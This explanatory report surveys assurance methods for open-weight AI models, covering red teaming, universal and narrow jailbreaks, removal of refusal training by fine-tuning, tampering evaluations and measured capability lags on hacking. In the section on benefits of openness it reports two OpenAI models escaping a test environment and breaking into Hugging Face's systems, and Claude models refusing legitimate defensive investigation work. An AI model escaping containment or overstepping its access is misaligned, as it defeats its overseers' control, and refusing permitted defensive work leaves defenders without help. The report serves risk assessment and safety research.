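# Assurance methods for open-weight AI models beyond pre-release red teaming

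## Open weights, red teaming and what assurance means

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Users can reach a closed model only through an interface its developer controls, such as a website, an app or a programming interface (API). Before releasing a closed model, a developer usually tests it for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or making biological weapons. Much of this testing is red teaming, in which people or programs try to make the model do harm or reveal what it could do. After release, the developer can still filter requests, watch for misuse and shut down accounts. The developer of an open-weight model can run the same tests, but loses most of these safeguards once the model is on other people's computers. Assurance methods for open-weight models are attempts to establish by other means how much risk such a model carries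 and whether that risk is acceptable.

### Weights, access and fine-tuning

A model's weights, also called parameters, are the numbers it uses to turn an input into an output. Training sets them, and they capture what the model has learned (Centre for Future Generations, *Beyond the binary*). Anyone with the weights and enough hardware therefore has a working model. The hardware needed varies widely. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calculates that running Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, takes at least eight Nvidia H100 processors, which together cost about $200,000, excluding the servers. A small version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 runs on a personal computer. People without the hardware can rent it from a cloud company.

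Many people call open-weight models "open source", usually wrongly, since most developers publish the weights but withhold the training data and code. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis written with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes a spectrum of access. At one end are models that nobody outside the company can use. Next are models that users reach through an app, an API, or an API that also allows some customisation. These are followed by models with downloadable weights, and at the far end are models whose weights, data and code are all published without restrictions. The step to downloadable weights is the important one because a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never take them back.

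The most capable open-weight models now come mostly from China. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. *Open Weight Models* (2026), by the software analyst firm RedMonk, counts 51% of 96 tracked models as open in some form. Openness is more a choice about a particular release than a fixed trait of a company. RedMonk notes that OpenAI went from the open GPT-2 to the closed GPT-3 and then, in 2025, to the open gpt-oss.

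Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data. It changes the model's weights, and therefore its behaviour, at a tiny fraction of the cost of the original training. A developer might use it to improve a model's command of a minority language or its drafting of legal documents. But fine-tuning a model on examples of compliance with harmful requests teaches it to stop refusing them. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that even fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can weaken a model's safety training by accident.

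### A red-teaming exercise from start to finish

The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes how OpenAI tested a family of three closed models before releasing them in July 2026. OpenAI started from a threat model, an account of who might misuse a system and how. For cyberattacks, it singled out an intrusion into industrial control systems, a self-spreading exploit for widely used software, and a multi-billion-dollar break-in at international banking systems. It then considered what holds existing attackers back in each case, such as a lack of skill, money or hardware.

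Testers also measured what the models could do without safeguards, because refusals would otherwise hide some abilities. For the biology tests in *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, OpenAI gave SecureBio, an outside group, both the likely launch version of its largest model, Sol, and a "railfree" version with no external guardrails or learned refusals. In the cyber tests, the two larger models found vulnerabilities and parts of exploits but could not carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets by themselves.

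The next step was to look for jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviours, rather than a particular one as a narrow jailbreak does. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of processor time on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, and human experts also looked for them. Outside testers sometimes get access that no real attacker has. In an account of its work with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, the company says the institute had access to unreleased prototypes of OpenAI's safeguards, model versions with guardrails removed and internal policy on biological misuse, and that individual defences were selectively disabled.

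When testers report a jailbreak, OpenAI reproduces it, builds a fix and tests again. It also keeps old attacks for reuse. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it checked the model against jailbreaks from earlier rounds, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). For GPT-5.6, the exercise ended with an internal report on the safeguards, a recommendation from the company's Safety Advisory Group, and the company's decision that the safeguards were sufficient.

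Even extensive testing before release may not rule out ways around a model's safeguards. Anthropic's closed model Fable 5 went through a public bug bounty, a scheme that invites outsiders to find flaws. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reported that about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours produced no universal jailbreak and two narrow ones on simpler tasks. Anthropic released the model on June 9, 2026. On June 12 the US government placed export controls on it after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards. They had prompted it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) classes this as a minor bypass that exposed only routine defensive work, and no universal jailbreak had been found by the end of June.

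Passing a red-team test supports the claim that a particular model, with a particular set of safeguards, withstood the attacks that particular testers tried with the time and access they had. A change in any of these calls for new evidence. For example, Anthropic added a filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, so the service that returned on July 1 was not quite the one the bounty hunters had attacked. Anthropic made a suitably limited claim about the next version, Fable 5.1, writing that it had "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak".

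OpenAI's reasons for concentrating on universal jailbreaks show how much the claim depends on the safeguards. A serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with a model, and an attacker who needs a new trick for each exchange soon faces prohibitive effort. That argument holds as long as every exchange goes through the safeguards, but someone who trains the refusals out of a downloaded copy has to do so only once.

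### Which safeguards survive the release of weights

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Its effects are stored in the weights, so a freshly downloaded model will still refuse. However, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes refusal training as often easy to reverse for anyone who has the weights. AISI's testers did not need to reverse it in DeepSeek V4-Pro. The model occasionally declined a hacking task, and they got past this by asking again. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that after OpenAI released gpt-oss, hundreds of "abliterated" versions, with the refusals removed, appeared online.

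Input and output filters are separate programs that read what goes into a model and what comes out, and block what looks dangerous. A developer can publish a filter alongside its model's weights, and Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia have released companion models for this purpose, but whoever runs the model can leave the filter out. According to UK AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, such tools are still useful because they prevent accidents, stop unsophisticated misuse and give companies something to build into their products.

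Monitoring looks for suspicious patterns across many conversations, including patterns that no single message would reveal. This requires access to the conversations, so a company that hosts an open-weight model for customers can monitor its own servers, but nobody can monitor a copy on a private machine. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, note that researchers struggle even to learn how far an open-weight model has spread and what people do with it. Account bans don't work either, because a person running a downloaded model has no account to close. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, contrasts this with Anthropic's closed models, whose users the company can cut off.

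Developers of open-weight models cannot force users to adopt later fixes. When outside evaluators found that an April 2025 update to OpenAI's closed model GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI returned everyone to an earlier version. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but people with bad intentions have reason to keep the old one, and businesses that have built products on it may never switch.

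As a last resort, a developer can withdraw a closed model quickly. When the export controls on Fable 5 took effect, Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended the model for all of them. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading over three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. Hosting sites can delete a model's files, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual misusers, but determined ones can find a copy elsewhere. UK AISI adds that a developer can make a harmful model obsolete sooner by offering a safer replacement.

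Closed models keep these protections only while their weights stay secret. Anyone who stole the weights could strip the safeguards in the same way, and would have a more capable model. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft as of December 2025, but thought current security might not stop sophisticated attackers.

### What openness offers

Most of the benefits of open-weight models come from the same lack of central control that makes them hard to safeguard. A hospital or ministry that runs a model on its own machines sends no data to the developer. The model is also a stable base to build on, because no outside company can alter or retire it. Open-weight models can also cost less to run. In UK AISI's tests, a long simulated network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, compared with an estimated $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek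 V4-Pro, although DeepSeek V4-Pro also got less far.

Adapting open-weight models serves people whom large developers tend to overlook, such as speakers of less common languages and people in specialised professions. It can also help those defending against cyberattacks. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* recounts how, in July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. Hugging Face's investigators first turned to Claude Opus and Fable, which refused a large part of the work because their guardrails misclassified it as hacking. Defenders who use an open-weight model can decide for themselves what it will refuse.

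Open weights give outside researchers the most direct access to a model. Some research on how models work internally requires the weights, and the release of DeepSeek-R1 allowed independent safety research on a model near the frontier. Red teams can also attack an open-weight model with the tools that real adversaries would use. However, having more people examine a model does not guarantee that anyone will find its flaws, and nobody can fully reproduce a model from its weights without the training data.

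There is also a political argument for open models. *Media Monitor* reports that Elizabeth Seger, of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, thinks the clearest case for them is that they prevent a mass concentration of power. Commercial interests also favor open models. Tech Policy Press' *Is Open Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* reports that 35 companies, including Microsoft and Palantir, signed an open letter in July 2026 warning Washington against restricting them too much. Hardware costs limit how far open models spread power, since a model that needs a $200,000 machine is usable mainly by those who can buy or rent one. These costs also limit misuse, and Tse and colleagues conclude that the risk from the very largest open-weight models comes mainly from well-resourced attackers.

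For models too weak to be dangerous, Bengio and colleagues think the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk, depending on how much risk decision-makers will tolerate. The difficult cases are models near the frontier, and open-weight models are now only months behind it.

### Assurance of what?

Assurance means evidence and argument that justify a stated degree of confidence that a risk is acceptable. A test score is evidence, and it becomes assurance only when someone shows how it bears on a specific risk. The object of that confidence must also be clear, because people use "safe" to describe three different things.

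An assurance claim can be about a model, meaning the weights themselves, or about a deployed service, which is a model together with its filters, monitoring and rules of access. For example, a developer might claim that its model cannot give a novice serious help with a biological weapon, even after determined fine-tuning. A claim about a service may not hold for the model alone, or for another service built on the same model. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, but Anthropic offered Fable to the general public behind strong safeguards and Mythos, with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners. Ordinary pre-release red teaming mostly supports claims about services.

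The remaining assurance claim would cover every model people can obtain, including modified copies. It would be that nobody can get a certain kind of dangerous help from any of them. Anthropic found that every other model it tried could produce the same exploit demonstration as the one in the Amazon report, including Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot's open-weight K2 line. Suspending Fable 5 therefore left that ability available in other models.

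Assessing releases one at a time can miss changes across the population of models. Developers and regulators often look at marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. Bengio and colleagues warn that each release in a series may add an acceptably small risk while the total becomes large. Claims about a developer's service no longer apply to copies of an open-weight model that leave the developer's servers, so assurance has to rest on the weights and on the state of the world they are released into.

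### The open technical problems

Casper and colleagues, a group of 22 researchers from universities, nonprofits, companies and UK AISI, identified 16 unsolved technical problems in managing the risks of open-weight models. They considered only safeguards that apply to open-weight releases and that users cannot trivially switch off, which rules out ordinary filters. To check what developers report doing, they also read the documentation of one popular model or model family from each of the ten organisations with the most Hugging Face downloads among those that released foundation models in 2025.

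| Area | Problems | An example | Developers mentioning it, of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of training data | 3 | Can a model pick up dangerous abilities from harmless-looking data? | 6 |
| Tamper-resistant training and "unlearning" | 3 | How can developers stop a model from looking up what it never learned? | 0 |
| Tampering evaluations | 4 | Which modifications should testers try when estimating the worst case? | 1 |
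| Staged deployment | 3 | If a developer holds back part of a model, can attackers reconstruct it? | 0 |
| Tracing models after release | 3 | How can researchers tell which model a modified copy descends from? | 0 |

Only one model in the count, OpenAI's gpt-oss, has a reported tampering evaluation, which tests what a model can do after someone has deliberately modified it. The count covers only models released up to October 2025, and developers may use methods they don't report. Casper and colleagues consider technical measures, leaving aside legal and organisational ones. Enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so they think the practical aim of protection against tampering is to make harmful modification sufficiently burdensome.

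## Why testing closed models before release cannot guarantee safety

A closed model that passes its red-team tests may be hard to misuse, but people who want to misuse AI can turn to other models. Open-weight models keep reaching abilities that only closed models had a few months before, and nobody can enforce safeguards on them. Any protection from a pass is therefore temporary. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

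1. A red-team pass covers one model behind one set of safeguards.
2. The harm a person can do with AI depends on the most capable model that person can get to cooperate, whoever made it.
3. Open-weight models reach the abilities of closed models after a lag.
4. A pass therefore protects against misuse of a particular ability only until an open-weight model has that ability too.

This protection lasts at most as long as the lag. It ends sooner if someone finds a serious jailbreak, steals the closed model's weights, or gets similar help from another company's less guarded model.

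### What a pass covers

A pass covers only what the testers tested, which is easy to forget when a model keeps its name through several versions. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that this had confused the debate over Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that helped prompt international warnings about AI hacking in April 2026. Testers had run some benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) on an earlier version, which was very close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in cyber abilities. The April version was much better at developing exploits, the programs that take advantage of a software flaw, so people who called the two models equal were describing an outdated version of Mythos.

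Whether a model passes a safety test also depends on the software around it. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hall reports that Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at Cambridge, thinks much of the danger lies in the "harness", the software that lets a model use tools, run code and act on its own. Avijit Ghosh, of Hugging Face, told Hall that safety increasingly depends on the whole system, including what an agent has permission to do and whether it runs in an isolated environment.

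### The best model an attacker can get

A closed model's refusal makes a difference only if the user cannot get the same help elsewhere. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) observed in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* that internet searches and open-weight models without safeguards were enough to solve most tasks in existing safety tests. A closed model can therefore score well on these tests by refusing tasks that an attacker could complete without it.

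To find cases where refusals matter, researchers generated 4,800 candidate questions and kept about 1% of them, including 50 on biology. Safety-trained Claude models refused these questions, and two weaker open-weight models usually got them wrong. The closed models' safeguards therefore withheld information that an attacker with only those weaker models usually could not get. But to check that the questions had answers, the researchers asked three stronger models that would respond, and two of these, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3, were open-weight. So even in 2025, larger open-weight models could answer questions that the smaller ones could not. An attacker can also combine models that each pass their own tests, so testing models one at a time can understate what they make possible together.

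Open-weight models are also widely used. Hall cites a Mozilla report that seven of the ten most-used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were open-weight models built in China. For this reason, Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubts that restricting American developers would keep comparable abilities from malicious people elsewhere.

A capable model is rarely all an attacker needs, so harm depends on more than the best available model. Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, gives an example in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). Researchers at Epoch AI used an open-weight model to build a web page that could take files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox. To do harm with it, a criminal would still have to put the page online and get victims to visit it. When some other step is the main obstacle,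 a better model adds less risk than its test scores suggest.

### How researchers measure the lag

Measuring the lag between closed and open-weight models requires choosing a test and a score on it. The lag at that score is the time between when a closed model first reached it and when an open-weight model first did. If no open-weight model has reached the score yet, the lag is unknown, but it is at least as long as the time since the closed model reached it.

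UK AISI's July 2026 study is the most detailed public measurement of AI models' hacking ability. The institute gave models 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a vulnerability or working out how a program functions without its source code. The easiest 18 suited people with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest 8 required at least ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts per task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it.

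AISI also used cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model has to break into step by step. One range, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, a closed model released just under seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a closed model from seven months earlier that had not been at the frontier.

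From these results, AISI estimated the lag at 4 to 7 months. Its internal tests had given 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI considers the range results weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than narrow tasks. A model might also stall on a range because it cannot carry out a long plan, even if it has the hacking skill for the next step. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

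In December 2026, AISI tested Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot had published in November, on three new ranges with stronger security measures. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes it as the first open-weight model to reach that level. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that Kimi completed the full attack on a small corporate network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version of the same network, Kimi succeeded once, while Mythos 5 came close but did not finish. A difference of one success in ten attempts could easily be luck, so the results support only the claim that the models are comparable. Mythos 5 dates from June, so the lag was about five months, and AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held. None of the networks had people defending them,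 so success there does not show that either model could break into a well-defended company.

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, with a separate version for cyber abilities. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts Z.ai's GLM-5.3 at 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models on the cyber score. The lag is shorter on the general score. Epoch AI estimated it at around three months in October 2025, and in May 2026 estimated that it had averaged four months since the start of the year.

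*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) also uses a general index compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was level with Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model released 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Raschka counts only publicly available models and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

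The longest estimates come from *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis by the people who run the WeirdML benchmark. It draws on 17 benchmarks and about 110 comparisons. Open-weight models were roughly 4 to 6 months behind on benchmarks with public questions and 8 to 10 months behind on those with private questions.

| Source | What the tests covered | Lag | Counted to |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, July 2026 | 70 narrow cyber tasks | 4 to 5 months | Open-weight release |
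| UK AISI, July 2026 | Cyber ranges (GLM-5.2) | Just under 7 months | Open-weight release |
| AISI, December 2026 | New, harder cyber ranges | About 5 months | Release of weights |
| Barry, October 2026 | Combined cyber score | 6 to 7 months | October 2026 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Combined general score | 4 months on average | Average since January 2026 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General index | 64 days | Release of weights |
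| Raschka, December 2026 | General index | 93 days | December 3, 2026 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months | Open-weight release |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months | Open-weight release |

### Why the figures differ

Some of the disagreement comes only from the choice of dates. Raschka's two figures for Kimi K3.1 Pro describe the same pair of models. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4, and his later figure adds the days that had passed since then. Epoch's cyber figure also counts up to the date of measurement. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, say it compares "today's best open-weight model" with the closed models of 6 to 7 months ago. GLM-5.3 had by then been available for about seven weeks. Counting to the release of its weights instead gives a gap of roughly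 five months, well within AISI's range.

Which ability is measured makes a larger difference. Raschka found that Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, was only 95 days behind on general abilities when its weights came out. But American and British government testers also asked it to develop exploits, and NIST, the US standards agency, reports that it failed on all 41 samples to achieve the most severe outcome, which lets an attacker take over the target. The most capable models succeeded on 20 of the 41 on average. The three-month lag on a general index would have been a badly misleading guide to that risk.

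The Decoder suggests that the contrast may come from how Kimi K3 was trained. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model by training Kimi K3 on its best outputs. If those outputs were mostly about general knowledge and programming, Kimi K3 would have learned less about hacking. This explanation is a guess based on an allegation. Lags also vary in areas with no security importance. In September 2026, Epoch AI found open-weight models about seven months behind at reasoning about how to assemble IKEA furniture.

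Flawed tests can also distort comparisons between models. When most models score close to the maximum, a large difference in ability can look small, and Epoch AI thinks this hid part of Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5. Public questions can end up in a model's training data, or developers can train towards them. The WeirdML team suspects that open-weight developers do this more, which would explain why open-weight models' lag looks almost twice as long on private tests. The team also notes that private tests can overstate the lag, because testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions private, and a faulty set-up there can lower the scores.

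Assurance should consider how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones on the dangerous ability itself, measured up to the day the weights are released. For hacking, the AISI and Epoch results agree fairly well on a lag of four to seven months. Public measurements are much scarcer for other dangers, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about them from its cyber results.

### Why the last lag need not predict the next

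The lag between closed and open-weight models can be measured only after an open-weight model has caught up, which the WeirdML team calls looking backwards. Defenders want to know when open-weight models will match today's best closed model, and that cannot be measured yet. AISI made the same reservation in July, noting that its measured lag of 4 to 7 months did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in the spring.

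Kimi K3.1 Pro has since matched a closed model released after those jumps, with about the usual lag. This suggests that the lag may still be useful for planning, but it is only one case. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could complete Zero Energy, the hardest of the new ranges. Two newer OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, have completed it, but no open-weight model has done so yet.

Dangerous abilities can also emerge suddenly. Z.ai's model card for *GLM-5.3* says the company built it on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and changed only the post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model skills and habits. Cyber ability grew "faster than we expected", and scores on tests of exploitation more than doubled. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* also describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with much more post-training. An open-weight developer may therefore be able to close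 a gap in ability without a new base model, and may not anticipate the change.

Companies' decisions also affect the lag. Moonshot put K3.1 Pro on its own services in October and published the weights by November 4. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company also deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits before releasing the weights. The model still matched Mythos 5 on AISI's ranges, though it might have done better without that reduction. Closed developers could lengthen the lag by making their models' outputs harder to copy, and open-weight developers could stop publishing their best models.

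Even the direction of the trend depends on how the lag is measured. AISI found a shorter lag on hacking in 2026 than in 2025. The WeirdML team found that the lag on its mix of benchmarks was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 appeared, and grew afterwards. Both findings could be right, since open-weight developers may have narrowed the gap in hacking while falling further behind in other areas.

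### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but gave access only to selected partners under a defensive programme called Project Glasswing. This was a stronger precaution than any round of red teaming, because most attackers could not send the model any requests.

Mythos Preview's advantage over other closed models soon shrank. It had been the first model to finish the cyber range "The Last Ones", completing it in three of ten runs. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23, and a week later AISI reported that GPT-5.5 had completed the range in two of ten. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that defenders' promised head start was disappearing faster than expected. But GPT-5.5 was also closed, so OpenAI could still put safeguards around it.

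Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in late August, after a delay. Lambert considers it the model that crossed the Mythos threshold "by all measures". If he is right, access controls could keep such abilities away from attackers for between four and a half and five months. Anthropic's findings from testing Mythos Preview, and the safeguards it built, had no effect on what people could do with GLM-5.3.

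It is less certain than Lambert suggests that the two models are equal. Epoch's cyber score supports him, since 6 to 7 months before mid-October is mid-March to mid-April, around the time of the announcement. But a combined score can hide a weakness in one area, and Mythos Preview stood out in exploit development. A more cautious reading would end the period with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which AISI compared directly with a Mythos model. Assuming that Mythos 5 is at least as capable as Mythos Preview, the period ended by November 4, a little under seven months after the announcement.

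How useful this lag was depended on how quickly defenders could act. The preparation margin is the lag minus the time defenders need to put protections in place. If the lag is five months, an organisation that needs three months to find and repair its weak points has two months to spare, while one that needs eight months is exposed for three. Organisations outside Anthropic's group of partners started later or had to work with other models.

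### Objections on cost, tools and the value of the lag

In the week of the announcement, Lambert had argued against alarm in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*. He recalls earlier warnings about GPT-2 and GPT-4, which he thinks came to little, but accepts that the danger to computer systems is more tangible this time. He mainly objects to the idea that an open-weight equivalent of Mythos would put its power in everyone's hands.

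One objection is that far more people can download a very large model than can afford to run it. Lambert guessed that Mythos might have around 8 trillion parameters, and that running such a model would take roughly 100 Nvidia H100 processors at about $10,000 a day. He offered the figures only to show his reasoning, but the general point was sound.

Later open-weight models were cheaper than this suggests. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, less than a tenth of Lambert's guess for Mythos. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced working Firefox exploits from published security fixes for roughly $1,000 each, before the fixes had reached users. Kimi K3.1 Pro's successful attacks in AISI's simulated networks cost about $42 each. In AISI's July tests, on narrow tasks that both models solved every time, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task, compared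 with $12.50 for the closed model it matched. These costs would not stop an ordinary criminal group. However, the hosting company may notice attackers who pay for each use, and attackers who avoid this by running the model themselves must pay for hardware.

Lambert's objection about tools is that a model is only part of a working system. Nobody outside Anthropic knew what harness Mythos used, and he expected it to contain innovations. An open-weight developer might match the model and still lack the rest of the system. Foerster's remarks support Lambert's view of how much the harness matters.

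Good harnesses may not be hard to get. Z.ai ran most of its cyber tests of GLM-5.3 in Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers. *How harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap* (Iozzo, May 2026) found that open-weight models trailed Anthropic's Opus on harder software, but that a good harness closed most of the gap. Iozzo tested the models on finding flaws, which is easier than building a complete attack, and compared them with Opus, which is weaker than Mythos. The results show that attackers can use better harnesses to make up part of the difference between models, but not necessarily all of it.

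The last objection concerns the lag itself. Lambert calls a delay of 6 to 18 months "a total blessing" because it is long enough to learn about new abilities while one company controls them, and short enough to keep open development alive. He also thinks it is unwise to let a single private company judge the security of essential infrastructure. Open-weight models close to the threshold would let others assess the danger themselves, and organisations could adapt these models to strengthen their own software.

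The measured lag for hacking, though, is 4 to 7 months, mostly below the range that Lambert welcomed. People also disagree about whether attackers or defenders gain more once the weights are released. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, thinks a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. Papadatos, who criticises the open release of dangerous abilities, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. The answer probably differs between organisations. A large software company can use a new model to search its code within days, while a small hospital has to wait for its suppliers.

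Lambert returned to the question in the autumn, more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights. He saw little public evidence that much had changed, and thought the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos itself had leaked in April. A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures followed in October. By the end of that month, he largely stood by his view but was nervous about it, and was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for an expensive and turbulent period of repairs.

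His early observation is evidence against predictions of immediate disaster. It is weaker evidence about the longer term, since attackers need time to adopt new tools and nobody can see what happens on private machines. The October disclosures are also inconclusive, because many of them reflect defenders finding flaws before attackers do, and they do not show how much of the activity involved open-weight models. All these objections concern how much harm follows when the lag ends. They do not refute the conclusion that a closed model's safeguards stop mattering for a given ability once people can get it elsewhere.

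### What red teaming closed models still achieves

Red teaming a closed model cannot make open-weight models take longer to catch up, but it can keep attackers from getting the model's abilities before then. If someone finds a universal jailbreak in the model's first week, attackers can use those abilities months before any open-weight model has them. If testers find the jailbreak first and developers fix it, defenders keep the time they need.

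This matters most for the abilities that only closed models have. When Kimi K3 failed on all 41 exploit samples, the safeguards on the models that succeeded were still keeping attackers from an ability that Kimi K3 lacked. The same was true in December 2026 of the safeguards on the OpenAI models that had completed Zero Energy. As open-weight models catch up, newer closed models move ahead, so closed-model safeguards can usually still control some dangerous abilities. Developers have to test each new model, and each round of testing protects a different set of abilities.

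Tests of what closed models can do without safeguards also help forecast what future open-weight models may be able to do, but not how safe those models will be. Martin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models in 2027.

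## Testing a model with its safeguards removed

The released version of an open-weight model can be a poor guide to what people will be able to do with it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI gave the company's gpt-oss-120b questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The model scored zero because it refused to answer. For a tampering evaluation, the researchers then trained a copy to comply and to do better at biology, and the copy scored above their rough baseline of 20% for human experts.

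The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* describes a model's capability as the upper limit of the threat, and its willingness to cooperate as the critical variable within that limit. Refusal training mainly changes willingness, and anyone with the weights can reverse that change, so a developer deciding whether to publish the weights needs to know the upper limit.

### The steps of a tampering evaluation

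According to Casper and colleagues, researchers have not yet settled on a standard procedure. The published tests differ in their details, but a full evaluation has six steps:

1. Choose the harms to test for.
2. Decide how much skill, money and data the attacker has.
3. Modify the model as that attacker would.
4. Elicit the best performance that the modified model can give.
5. Compare the results with those of reference models and, where possible, human experts.
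6. State how far the true worst case could be from the result.

Testers usually focus on a few kinds of severe misuse. OpenAI tracks three categories of risk: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own development. Its researchers maximised gpt-oss's biological and cyber abilities. They left out self-improvement because the model was far from a dangerous level and a little more training was unlikely to bring it there.

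Testers then have to define the chosen harm in a way they can measure. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) deals with uplift, the extra ability that a model gives a non-expert to plan or carry out a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attack. To measure uplift, testers have to specify who the users are, what information they could get without the model, which attacks count, how to score the results, and how large an effect matters.

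An attacker might modify a model to stop it refusing requests, or to make it better at a dangerous task by training it further on material from that field. People can also make a model better at dangerous tasks unintentionally, because training that improves its general biology or security skills may improve its harmful ones too.

Elicitation means trying to get a model to perform as well as it can. Testers might vary the instructions, give the model a web browser or a programming environment, or allow it many attempts. Meta, for example, gives a model ten attempts at each hacking challenge and counts the challenge as solved if any attempt succeeds, since a real attacker can also try again.

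*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists three main ways to test for misuse: automated tests, expert red teaming, and trials that compare people with and without access to the model. Developers' published tampering evaluations rely mostly on automated tests, which are easy to repeat for every modified version.

Comparing the model without safeguards to other open-weight models shows whether its release would add to what people can already download. Comparing it to a closed model whose risks the developer has already assessed helps the developer judge how dangerous it is by the same standards. Comparing its answers to those of human experts gives a sense of how good they are in absolute terms.

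### How capable an attacker to assume

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data, and a seven-figure dollar computing budget. They assumed the attacker could not train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. This is a sensible upper limit on attacker capability for a release decision, because someone who could build an equivalent model would gain little from a free one.

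Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) assumes a much weaker attacker, a malicious user who is not an expert in developing language models. Meta therefore did no malicious fine-tuning of Code World Model (CWM), a fairly small open-weight model (32 billion parameters) for writing and reasoning about computer code. It tested CWM as released, found it no more dangerous than three existing open-weight models, and published the weights. Meta accepts that a more complete evaluation would include malicious fine-tuning, and plans to explore it for later models.

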